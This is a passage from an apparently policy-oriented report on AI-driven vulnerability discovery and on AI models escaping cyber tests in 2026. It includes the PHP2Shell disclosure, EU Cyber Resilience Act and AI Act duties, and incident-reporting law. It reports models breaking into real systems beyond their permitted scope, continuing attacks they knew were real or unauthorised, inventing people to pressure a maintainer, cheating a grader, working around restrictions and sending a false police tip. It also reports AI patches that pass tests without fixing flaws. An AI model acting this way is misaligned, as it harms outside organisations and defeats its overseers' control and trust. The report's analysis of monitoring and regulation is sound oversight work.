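Intelligence services can set up front companies to get controlled access, though, and a maintainer who works alone may never apply. Defenders' advantage is also temporary. If models can go from under 20% to over 85% on a test in less than two years, freely downloadable models will probably have today's restricted skills before long. Controlled access gives defenders a head start that helps only if they use it to repair software.

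Developers can also monitor how customers use a model and close the accounts of those who use it to attack others. Monitoring can reveal a campaign made up of requests that each look innocent, which is how Anthropic caught the espionage group. But the group had breached some of its targets by then, and developers can't monitor a copy that runs on an attacker's own computers, even if the law requires monitoring.

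### Can AI write the repairs too?

If AI can find thousands of flaws, it might also fix them. Three researchers at the password company 1Password tested this on six serious and complicated flaws, using ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with the access that vetted defenders get. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), a repair counted as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did. The models had a single attempt in some trials, could improve their repairs after automatic checks in others, and were free to explore in a third set. The researchers also varied how much correct information the models received.

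Both models had a low success rate. They often closed some routes of attack and left others open, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that a largely automatic repair system is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix known flaws. The study deliberately chose difficult cases, and developers have released stronger models since, so the result is weak evidence about simple repairs or the models of December 2026. It still shows why a skilled person has to check a fix that passes its tests.

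Safer programming languages would prevent many flaws. In older languages such as C, a programmer can accidentally let a program write past the end of a block of memory or use memory it has already released. An intruder may be able to use such a mistake to take control of the computer. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these mistakes by rejecting code that might use released memory and by stopping a running program before it writes past the end of a block. On the dashboard for Anthropic's bug-finding work, Anthropic (2026), roughly two thirds of the flaws with public identification numbers are memory errors of this kind.

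That share may partly reflect what Claude is good at finding, but it suggests that switching programming languages would remove a large part of the problem. Switching would not prevent mistakes in checking passwords or permissions. Rewriting old software also takes years and can introduce new mistakes, so new code would benefit first.

### Duties to report, repair and pay

Most handling of software flaws follows custom rather than law. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the maintainer privately, and both keep the flaw secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the maintainer prepares a fix. For each finding it reports or plans to report, Anthropic also publishes a *hash*, a code computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the finding hasn't been altered.

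The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) adds legal duties for companies that sell software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to:

- send an early warning within 24 hours;
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy.

The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reports help other defenders react, but only after the first victims have been harmed. While lawmakers were negotiating the Act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that a government collection of unpatched flaws would tempt spies. The final text lets the authorities delay passing on a report for security reasons, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

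The Act's larger duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, list their main software components and normally provide security updates for at least five years. If a manufacturer finds a flaw in an open-source component, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. This could matter a great deal because it brings paid engineers to code that volunteers maintain. The Act largely exempts the volunteers and doesn't fine the organisations that support them.

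Liability gives companies a financial reason to repair software. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can be liable when a missing security update makes its product unsafe. But only individuals can claim compensation, and software developed outside commercial activity is exempt. AI makes it harder to judge what a careful company would do. If researchers report 1,000 flaws to a firm that can repair 100 a month, a fair court would ask whether the firm started with the dangerous ones, rather than whether any flaws remained.

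None of these rules is specific to AI, although they cover AI software that companies sell as a product. They would help against attackers with or without AI, and against a model that attacks by accident. But they will be slow to take effect, since the main duties start a year from now and old equipment will stay in use long after that.

### Many more flaws, slightly more attacks

Security researchers give publicly known flaws CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers. By mid-November 2026 they had recorded over 100,000 that year, more than twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, attributes most of the increase to AI. In the middle of 2026, FIRST, an association of security response teams, had forecast about 66,000 for the whole year, according to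 APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the recorded flaws. A steady share can sound reassuring, but the number of exploited flaws still doubles if the total doubles:

1.4% of 50,000 = 700

1.4% of 100,000 = 1,400

The actual increase is probably smaller, because the share was higher in 2025. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025, so 1,400 would be about 1.6 times as many. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, only 12% above the average pace of 2025. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%.

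Attackers haven't started exploiting more new flaws within a month of publication. They exploited about 200 that quickly in the first half of 2026, similar to the figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025 in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). So far, AI seems to have increased defenders' workload much more than the number of flaws attackers use. However, the count leaves out undetected attacks and doesn't measure how much damage each flaw caused.

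Anthropic's dashboard shows where the extra work builds up. Claude models identify possible flaws, and outside security firms reproduce some of them and write reports for the software's maintainers. Anthropic sends others to the maintainers without that outside check.

| Stage | Total by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
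| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent directly | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in May, when the same dashboard showed 97 repairs for 1,596 reports (preserved in Openwall, 2026). But the number of unrepaired flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Over the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about 3. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

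VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, with 4,866 more reported, so about 4% were fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic's total of 629 is higher because it covers all the repairs the company knows about. By either count, most of the reported flaws are still open.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also questions the quality of the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. This is compatible with Anthropic's 94% rate of confirmed findings, which covers only the reports that outside firms checked and includes real bugs that maintainers may consider harmless or already know about.

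The criticism is weaker when applied to the whole project. Cornelißen points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without any entry in the ledger. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume. A company with thousands of engineers and an automatic update system can handle a volume of reports that would overwhelm five volunteers.

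### The October emergency in PHP

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an outsider run programs on a web server without logging in.

The first warning came more than two years earlier, in 2024, when a PHP developer noticed signs of one of the flaws while repairing something else, but nobody knew how an attacker could use it. Every possible repair had a drawback, such as breaking other software. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work kept stalling. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

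AI-assisted research made the danger obvious. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet on 30 July 2026. On 11 August it showed that an outsider could take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. From then on, fixing it was the top priority for the Foundation's security staff. On 24 August, the cloud security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it.

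A repair to PHP reaches users through other organisations, which package the project's source code for different operating systems and cloud services, as Barnes explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (2026). The PHP team therefore gave these distributors the repair in advance. It also worked with companies that filter website traffic, such as Cloudflare, so they could block attacks on sites that updated late.

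The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks. On 20 October their identification numbers began to circulate online, and a video that Calif had published by mistake revealed more. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that PHP moved the release up a day but couldn't publish at once because distributors were still packaging the repair. Then Chainguard, one of those distributors, released repaired software more than six hours before everyone else. Attackers could study it to find the flaw while most users still had no update.

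Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the early release. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) rejects that defence because the reports didn't hold up. But Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October and several more in the hours before the official release, according to a statement that Tsai quotes in *PHP2Shell* (2026). Some attackers had evidently started early, though Amazon couldn't tell whether their attempts would have worked on real servers. In any case, one company was poorly placed to decide for everyone else.

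Operators spent release day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to check that it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites.

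The mass break-in that many feared did not happen. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses by 26 October. Attackers also broke into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made vulnerable. Researchers at the security firm Dream later described what appeared to be an AI-assisted Chinese campaign that had taken control of 25 servers, some in a network linked to the US government.

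In *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026), a security reporter asks whether the industry overreacted. The small number of known victims doesn't prove that it did, because fast updates may have kept that number low. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits both the coordination and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit on ordinary servers. The security firm Trail of Bits says it has since built a reliable exploit, which it hasn't released. That is a good reason to treat unpatched servers as a continuing danger.

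### Which step could have gone better?

The delay after 2024 did the most damage, because an earlier repair would have prevented the emergency. More money and a better way of making decisions would have helped. PHP's security team now allows majority decisions, and the Foundation has hired people to handle reports and strengthen the code. A rule on AI models would have made no difference in 2024, and in 2026 a badly designed one might have delayed the audit that finally got the flaw repaired.

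The leak is harder to prevent. If 50 organisations know a secret and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. Telling fewer organisations lowers that risk but leaves more users without a repair on the day. Contracts with penalties for breaking an embargo might have deterred Chainguard, but wouldn't have stopped Calif's accident. A regulator could also have collected evidence of early attacks and decided with PHP whether to release sooner. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty might not have produced that evidence, because an attempt against a decoy isn't clearly a successful attack on anybody's product.

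Preparation would have helped most on release day. An organisation with an up-to-date list of its software can see in minutes whether it runs PHP. The Act will make manufacturers keep such lists for their products, but a hospital or city council needs one for all the software it runs. Traffic filters also protected some sites before they had updated, because the PHP project had arranged the filters weeks earlier.

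Old installations remain the hardest to protect. The PHP project released fixes only for version 8.2 and later, although others helped adapt them for some older versions. Greig cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions that no longer get updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the fix. Their owners may not know they are vulnerable, so someone has to find and warn them, or their hosting companies have to replace the old software.

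### Who gains in the long run?

Optimists argue that defenders should gain the advantage because a program contains a limited number of flaws, and one good fix can protect everyone who installs it. Developers can also search new code for flaws before they release it, when attackers can't yet see it. Anthropic reports early gains among its partners, saying that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

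On the optimistic view, developers face a heavy load of repairs in 2026 because AI is exposing mistakes that had accumulated for decades, and the number of new reports should fall once those mistakes are fixed. The number of exploited flaws has stayed fairly steady, which supports this view for now.

Others reply that finding flaws was never the main difficulty. A defender has to fix every dangerous flaw and persuade every user to install the updates, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works. Publishing a fix can also increase the danger for people who delay installing it, because it shows attackers where to look. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a fix, and attackers need 14 days to turn that fix into a working attack. The company is then exposed for 16 days. If attackers come to need only one day, it is exposed for 29.

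Repairs can also be incomplete, whether people or AI write them. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one that the October repair hadn't fully fixed. Since July, PHP's team had also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to check and group reports, but a person makes each decision. If AI also writes a growing share of the world's software, it may add new flaws while researchers are still repairing the old ones.

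Defenders can probably keep up at companies that write, update and run their own software. That is less likely for small open-source projects and for equipment that nobody updates, where a better bug-finding model mainly adds to the list of unfinished fixes. The most useful spending now is therefore on people who can check reports, write fixes and get them installed. Restricting dangerous models is still worthwhile if it gives those people more time without denying them access to the models.

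### How to tell whether defenders are catching up

Repeated searches of the same software would test the claim that flaws are running out. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program, a second team independently finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws, which suggests that it has found about 40% of all of them:

100 × 80 ÷ 40 = 200 flaws in total

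If only four appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 2,000. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The method underestimates the total if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, as two AI models might, so the teams should search in different ways. Anthropic's new scanning service will search the same open-source projects periodically, which could show whether the estimates fall over time.

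Researchers need to measure the speed of repair separately. For each serious flaw, they could record when a repair became available, when half and then 90% of users had installed it, and when the first attack succeeded. If attacks came earlier each year while installation times stayed the same, the people who see repair as the bottleneck would be right, however many flaws AI had found.

Controlled access is harder to judge because nobody can see what attackers would have done with the strongest models. Researchers could compare the months before and after a freely downloadable model matched the capabilities of a restricted one. A sharp rise in attacks afterwards would mean the restriction had been preventing many of them. If attacks barely changed, or if investigators often found that attackers had already been using the flaws that vetted defenders reported, the case for restricting models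 would be much weaker.

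## Do safety rules reach a model that leaves its test environment?

The AI Act lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers must assess and reduce. But safety law usually applies to products that a company sells, and the AI models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 mostly did so while developers were still training or testing them. The European Commission says the Act applies throughout a model's life, but several legal experts doubt that it covers models that are not yet on sale.

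### What happened in 2026

In May, some of OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI maintains that its agents used the service only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. The independent researchers who revealed the incident in September wrote that the agents had also tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm that they had.

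That spring, OpenAI's agents also took over a disused German-language wiki. Over two months they wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to exchange messages. Outside researchers discovered this too. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

The most serious incident came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models left their isolated environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company did not intend to release. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out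 that its models were responsible. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious this was.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six where Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. In the worst case, Claude obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. After a later and much larger search, Anthropic reported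 a total of four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside firm.

Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in the last week of July. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people online to pressure its maintainer. The institute reviewed 122 runs with seven models and counted 19 actions outside the permitted scope, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no real-world harm, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews).

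According to Soares, Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a hacking test. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, both in tests and in the company's everyday work. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

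### Mistakes about the test, and worse

Some of these models seem to have misunderstood where they were. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. But a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests had left the connection open, and Claude took the real companies it found for part of the exercise. Google similarly says that Gemini thought the login details it guessed were within the scope of the test. A human security tester given the same false instructions might have made the same mistake.

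But a false belief explains only part of what Claude did. The three models in Anthropic's July report behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, and did not stop on that account.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
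- A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That assessment is fair for the newest model but lenient for Opus 4.7. The pattern is encouraging if it means newer models behave better, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

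Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but carried on. They were looking for ways to pass a hacking test, and many continued for days after finding the answer because they wrongly believed that the grader required more. Other agents refused to take part. OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more common during the research model's training, and that the training had rewarded it. The conduct therefore came partly from the model's training, and clearer instructions might not have prevented it.

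The British test also points to something worse than confusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, it reported that this did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In most of the website incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which is also hard to call a misunderstanding.

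A company can prevent most mistakes about scope by disconnecting the test from the internet and saying clearly what is off limits. But a model that knowingly does something wrong in a test could do so again after release, when it has internet access because customers want it.

### A product law and a model nobody can buy

The AI Act is product legislation, like the EU's rules on toys and lifts, and many of its duties depend on whether a company has "placed" something on the European market. That usually makes sense because products like toasters rarely harm the public before they are sold, but an AI agent can break into other people's computers before it has any customers.

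Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes people can set the boundaries of an AI system when they deploy it, and that its risks then stay fairly stable. Agents undermine both assumptions. Gianmarco Gori, the legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on an unreleased model.

The wording of the Act supports the Commission's reading that a provider's duties last from the start of training until the model's retirement. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, and a provider can know this before training ends.

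Other parts of the Act support the doubters. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models that a company uses for research before placing them on the market. Article 2's exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and a model's escape from a closed test does not really fit that description.

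The strength of each side's case depends on whether and when the developer releases the model. If a developer runs a hacking test on a model it already sells in Europe, the duties on that model clearly apply, and the developer can hardly avoid them by calling the test research. If the model goes on sale six months after an escape, the developer must at least have dealt with the danger by then, though it is less certain that the AI Office could have intervened on the day of the escape. The Commission's case is weakest for a model that the developer never releases, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

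The Commission may have ways around that problem. OpenAI reports that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private data to a public page. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the European market at the time, the Commission could build a case on that model's conduct. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one main training run as the same model. If the research model shared a main training run with a product OpenAI sells in Europe, its conduct might count as part of that product's history.

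A third possibility is to examine the company's risk assessment instead of the escape. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice, in which they promise to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The AI Office could check whether they did so without first proving that the Act covers every test.

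Even if the Commission wins the argument, some of its powers are poorly suited to these cases. Withdrawing a model from the market achieves nothing if the model was never on the market. A fine would still hurt the developer, and the Commission has influence over any developer that wants to sell other models in Europe.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see a deeper problem. Regulators hold a company responsible because they assume that its staff can foresee the risks of their work and control them, and autonomous AI weakens both assumptions. Knowledge is also scattered among the companies that build, adapt and use a system. They conclude that supervision after the event becomes ineffective as a way of managing risk. (Microsoft funded the research, though the authors take responsibility for its views.)

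The argument applies less to a developer that tests its own model, because one company then has most of the knowledge and control. But even Anthropic's incidents arose from a misunderstanding between two companies about who had disconnected what. A developer could no longer call an escape unforeseeable after July 2026, though it might have done so in April.

### Should the law start earlier?

The best reason to cover unreleased models is that a company may never release its most capable ones. If safety duties began only at release, the company could use such a model internally to build the next one without any safety duties to the AI Office. If the model broke into outsiders' systems, it would harm them just as much as a released model would.

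But there are good reasons for the research exemption. A university could not handle a developer's paperwork for every experiment, and hacking tests are one of the main ways to discover that a model is dangerous. Fines for what goes wrong in a test might lead companies to test less, or to check their records less carefully afterwards. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to check its records, and two of the three victims probably still wouldn't know about them if it hadn't.

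A narrow duty would avoid most of this difficulty. The law could require any company that tests a highly capable model's hacking skills to isolate the test properly, keep full records and tell the regulator if the model reaches somebody else's systems. It would not punish the company for the model doing badly in the test. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, also wants clearer rules and fines that deter violations, rather than a ban on research.

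Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. As of early December the Commission had not opened a formal case against either company, but the dispute may soon reach that stage.

### Which incidents must a company report?

Regulators have to know about an escape before they can investigate it, so Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that no deadline obviously applies when a model does something nobody intended but causes no measurable damage.

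OpenAI's three incidents show how much room that leaves. The company told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. It also filed a report on the takeover of the German wiki, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed in *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), an AFP story in The Star. "We have seen many losses of control recently," Regnier said. He would not tell reporters when the report had arrived, which matters because the agents had taken over the site months earlier.

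OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv and Soares both write that the Act required one. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. (Euractiv also lists the wiki as unreported, which Regnier's statement contradicts.)

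RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days, which weakens any argument by OpenAI that harmless tasks do not make a serious incident. OpenAI could also say that the agents were still in training, which again raises the question of whether the Act covers models at that stage. In May the reporting duty already applied to models on the market, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking it.

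Under a narrow reading, regulators would receive reports of disasters but few reports of the near misses that come before them. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because the same fault may cause a crash next time. In September, OpenAI said that the AI community lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to Euronews (2026). OpenAI has since adopted an internal framework meant to speed up disclosure, and revealed further cases when it did so, but it can change that framework at any time.

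American law requires less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events", and he wants legislators to expand them. One of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October shows what expanding the laws would involve.

### A false tip to the police

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

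The delay looks bad beside the American deadlines. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York will give them 72 hours, so two months is about four times the one and twenty times the other. But those deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the legal definition. Section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results;
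- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get past controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The false tip fits none of them. It injured nobody and was not close to causing a catastrophe, and if it deceived anyone, it deceived the police rather than Anthropic. Haiku 4.5 may not count as a frontier model, because California's law covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line. New York's law follows the same template and is not yet in force. On these facts, Anthropic had no duty under either law to report the tip.

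Even if the tip had counted as a reportable incident, perhaps because officers acted on it and hurt an innocent man, the deadlines might have made little difference, because California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. If a model sends a tip on 1 July and the company discovers it on 25 August, a report on 1 September comes 62 days after the tip but only 7 days after the discovery. That report would meet California's deadline and miss New York's by four days. Neither deadline would have helped the police before 25 August, because nobody yet knew about the incident.

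To shorten that period, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents, or at least to search their records regularly. It would also have to specify whose knowledge counts. OpenAI told the public about Hugging Face one day after it made the connection, but the delay was longer if measured from May, when one of its teams saw the first signs.

Johnston's general point holds for the police tip, but the Hugging Face break-in is less clear-cut. OpenAI's models got past its controls during a test that the company had designed to measure hacking rather than to provoke an escape. A lawyer could argue that this falls under California's fourth category. The argument would depend on whether the models had *deceived* OpenAI and whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe on the scale the law covers. A simpler rule would require developers to report every case in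 which a model enters someone else's system without permission, whatever the damage. Regulators would receive more trivial reports, but they would not have to wait for someone to get hurt before hearing about an incident.

### Disconnecting the tests

After the October disclosures, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI is building more isolated environments for its research, and the British institute is adding finer controls on what a model under test can reach. Harshvardhan Pandit has suggested that regulators could require limits like these.

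Disconnecting a test environment takes little effort and would have prevented several of these incidents. If Anthropic's tests had been offline, as everyone involved believed, Claude would have been correct in assuming it was in a simulation. But someone has to check that the environment is closed. Anthropic found out about the open connection months later, and OpenAI had tested its closed environment before its models got out through flaws nobody knew about. A rule that only told developers to disconnect their tests would not have exposed either company's problem in advance. Requiring an outside specialist to try to get a connection out of the test environment before the model goes in might have revealed Anthropic's open connection.

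Offline tests also reveal less. Mythos 5 might not have invented people to pressure a maintainer if there had been no maintainer to contact. Anthropic wants a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to tests against the danger. Some of the website incidents happened during Anthropic's everyday work, where cutting off the agent's internet access would often mean giving up the task.

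### Limits on what an agent may do

Developers already had better protection than they were using in testing. OpenAI's commercial products come with instructions, filters and automatic reviews that were missing from the July test. In later tests of the same kind, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut the rate at which a model compromised computer systems by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did.

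Testers remove such safeguards to learn what the model could do for someone who had removed them. Filters that make the model refuse have to go because they would distort the measurement, but testers can keep software that monitors the model and stops it from leaving the test environment.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most severe alerts go to staff who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is promising, but it probably overstates how well the monitors would catch the next incident, which may look different, because OpenAI improved them with knowledge of this one.

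It also helps to give a model an acceptable way to fail. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other while breaking the rules. OpenAI is now training its models to report that a task is broken or impossible, or to stop, instead of trying ever riskier methods.

A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow a dangerous model, according to OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). This power could matter if a company refused to act, but in July OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day its security alert went off. The delay came earlier, while the models were active and nobody in charge understood what they were doing, and an official with the power to shut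 them down would have known even less.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders with access to a company's records could notice what its own staff overlook. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

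In November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report on an escape might describe an unrepaired flaw. But a delay of a few weeks could also keep the report from the public during the next model's release, when people would most want to read it.

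Access to the full records matters because these incidents are rare. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. An evaluator who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000. In practice, an evaluator would need to search the complete records with software, which an outsider with a small sample cannot do.

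The evaluators can also check a company's own account of an incident. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face incident and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. Anthropic arranged for METR to review all the transcripts from its incidents. These are advantages over the RubyGems and wiki cases, where outsiders had to work from the traces the agents had left in public.

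Still, the evaluators are there because the companies invited them. They cannot order anyone to stop a test, and the announcements don't require them to tell the AI Office about reportable findings. METR is working at both companies, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. A law could guarantee access to the records, protect the evaluators' right to publish and require them to pass serious findings to a regulator. The companies would then find it harder to withdraw the invitation after an embarrassing report.

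### What would settle it

A decision about the Hugging Face break-in could settle most of the legal question if the Commission based it on the research model that OpenAI never released. If OpenAI challenged the decision in court, the judges would have to decide whether the Act's duties begin when a model is trained or when it is put on the market. If the Commission relied only on GPT-5.6 Sol, or accepted promises from the company and closed the case, other developers would learn little about their duties for models they keep in-house. Lawmakers could also settle the question by writing those duties into the Act, probably sooner than the courts could rule.

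Even after a ruling for the Commission, the AI Office would need evidence of whether the law works in practice. It could publish four dates for every escape it learns of: when the model first went beyond its limits, when anyone at the company noticed, when the company reported it and when the victim found out. It should also record who noticed first. If companies began to find and report most incidents within days, the general duty would be working. If security researchers and victims kept finding them first, as they did with RubyGems, the wiki and Hugging Face, there would be a very strong case for compulsory monitoring and a separate reporting rule for escapes, however the judges interpret Article 55.

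Evaluators could test whether isolation is enough by repeatedly putting each new model in a sealed copy of the internet, telling it clearly which systems are off limits and counting how often it attacks them. A rate close to zero would suggest that most of the trouble in 2026 came from badly run tests. If capable models still attacked systems they knew were off limits, as Mythos 5 did when the British institute replayed its test, better test environments would protect outsiders only until the model's release.

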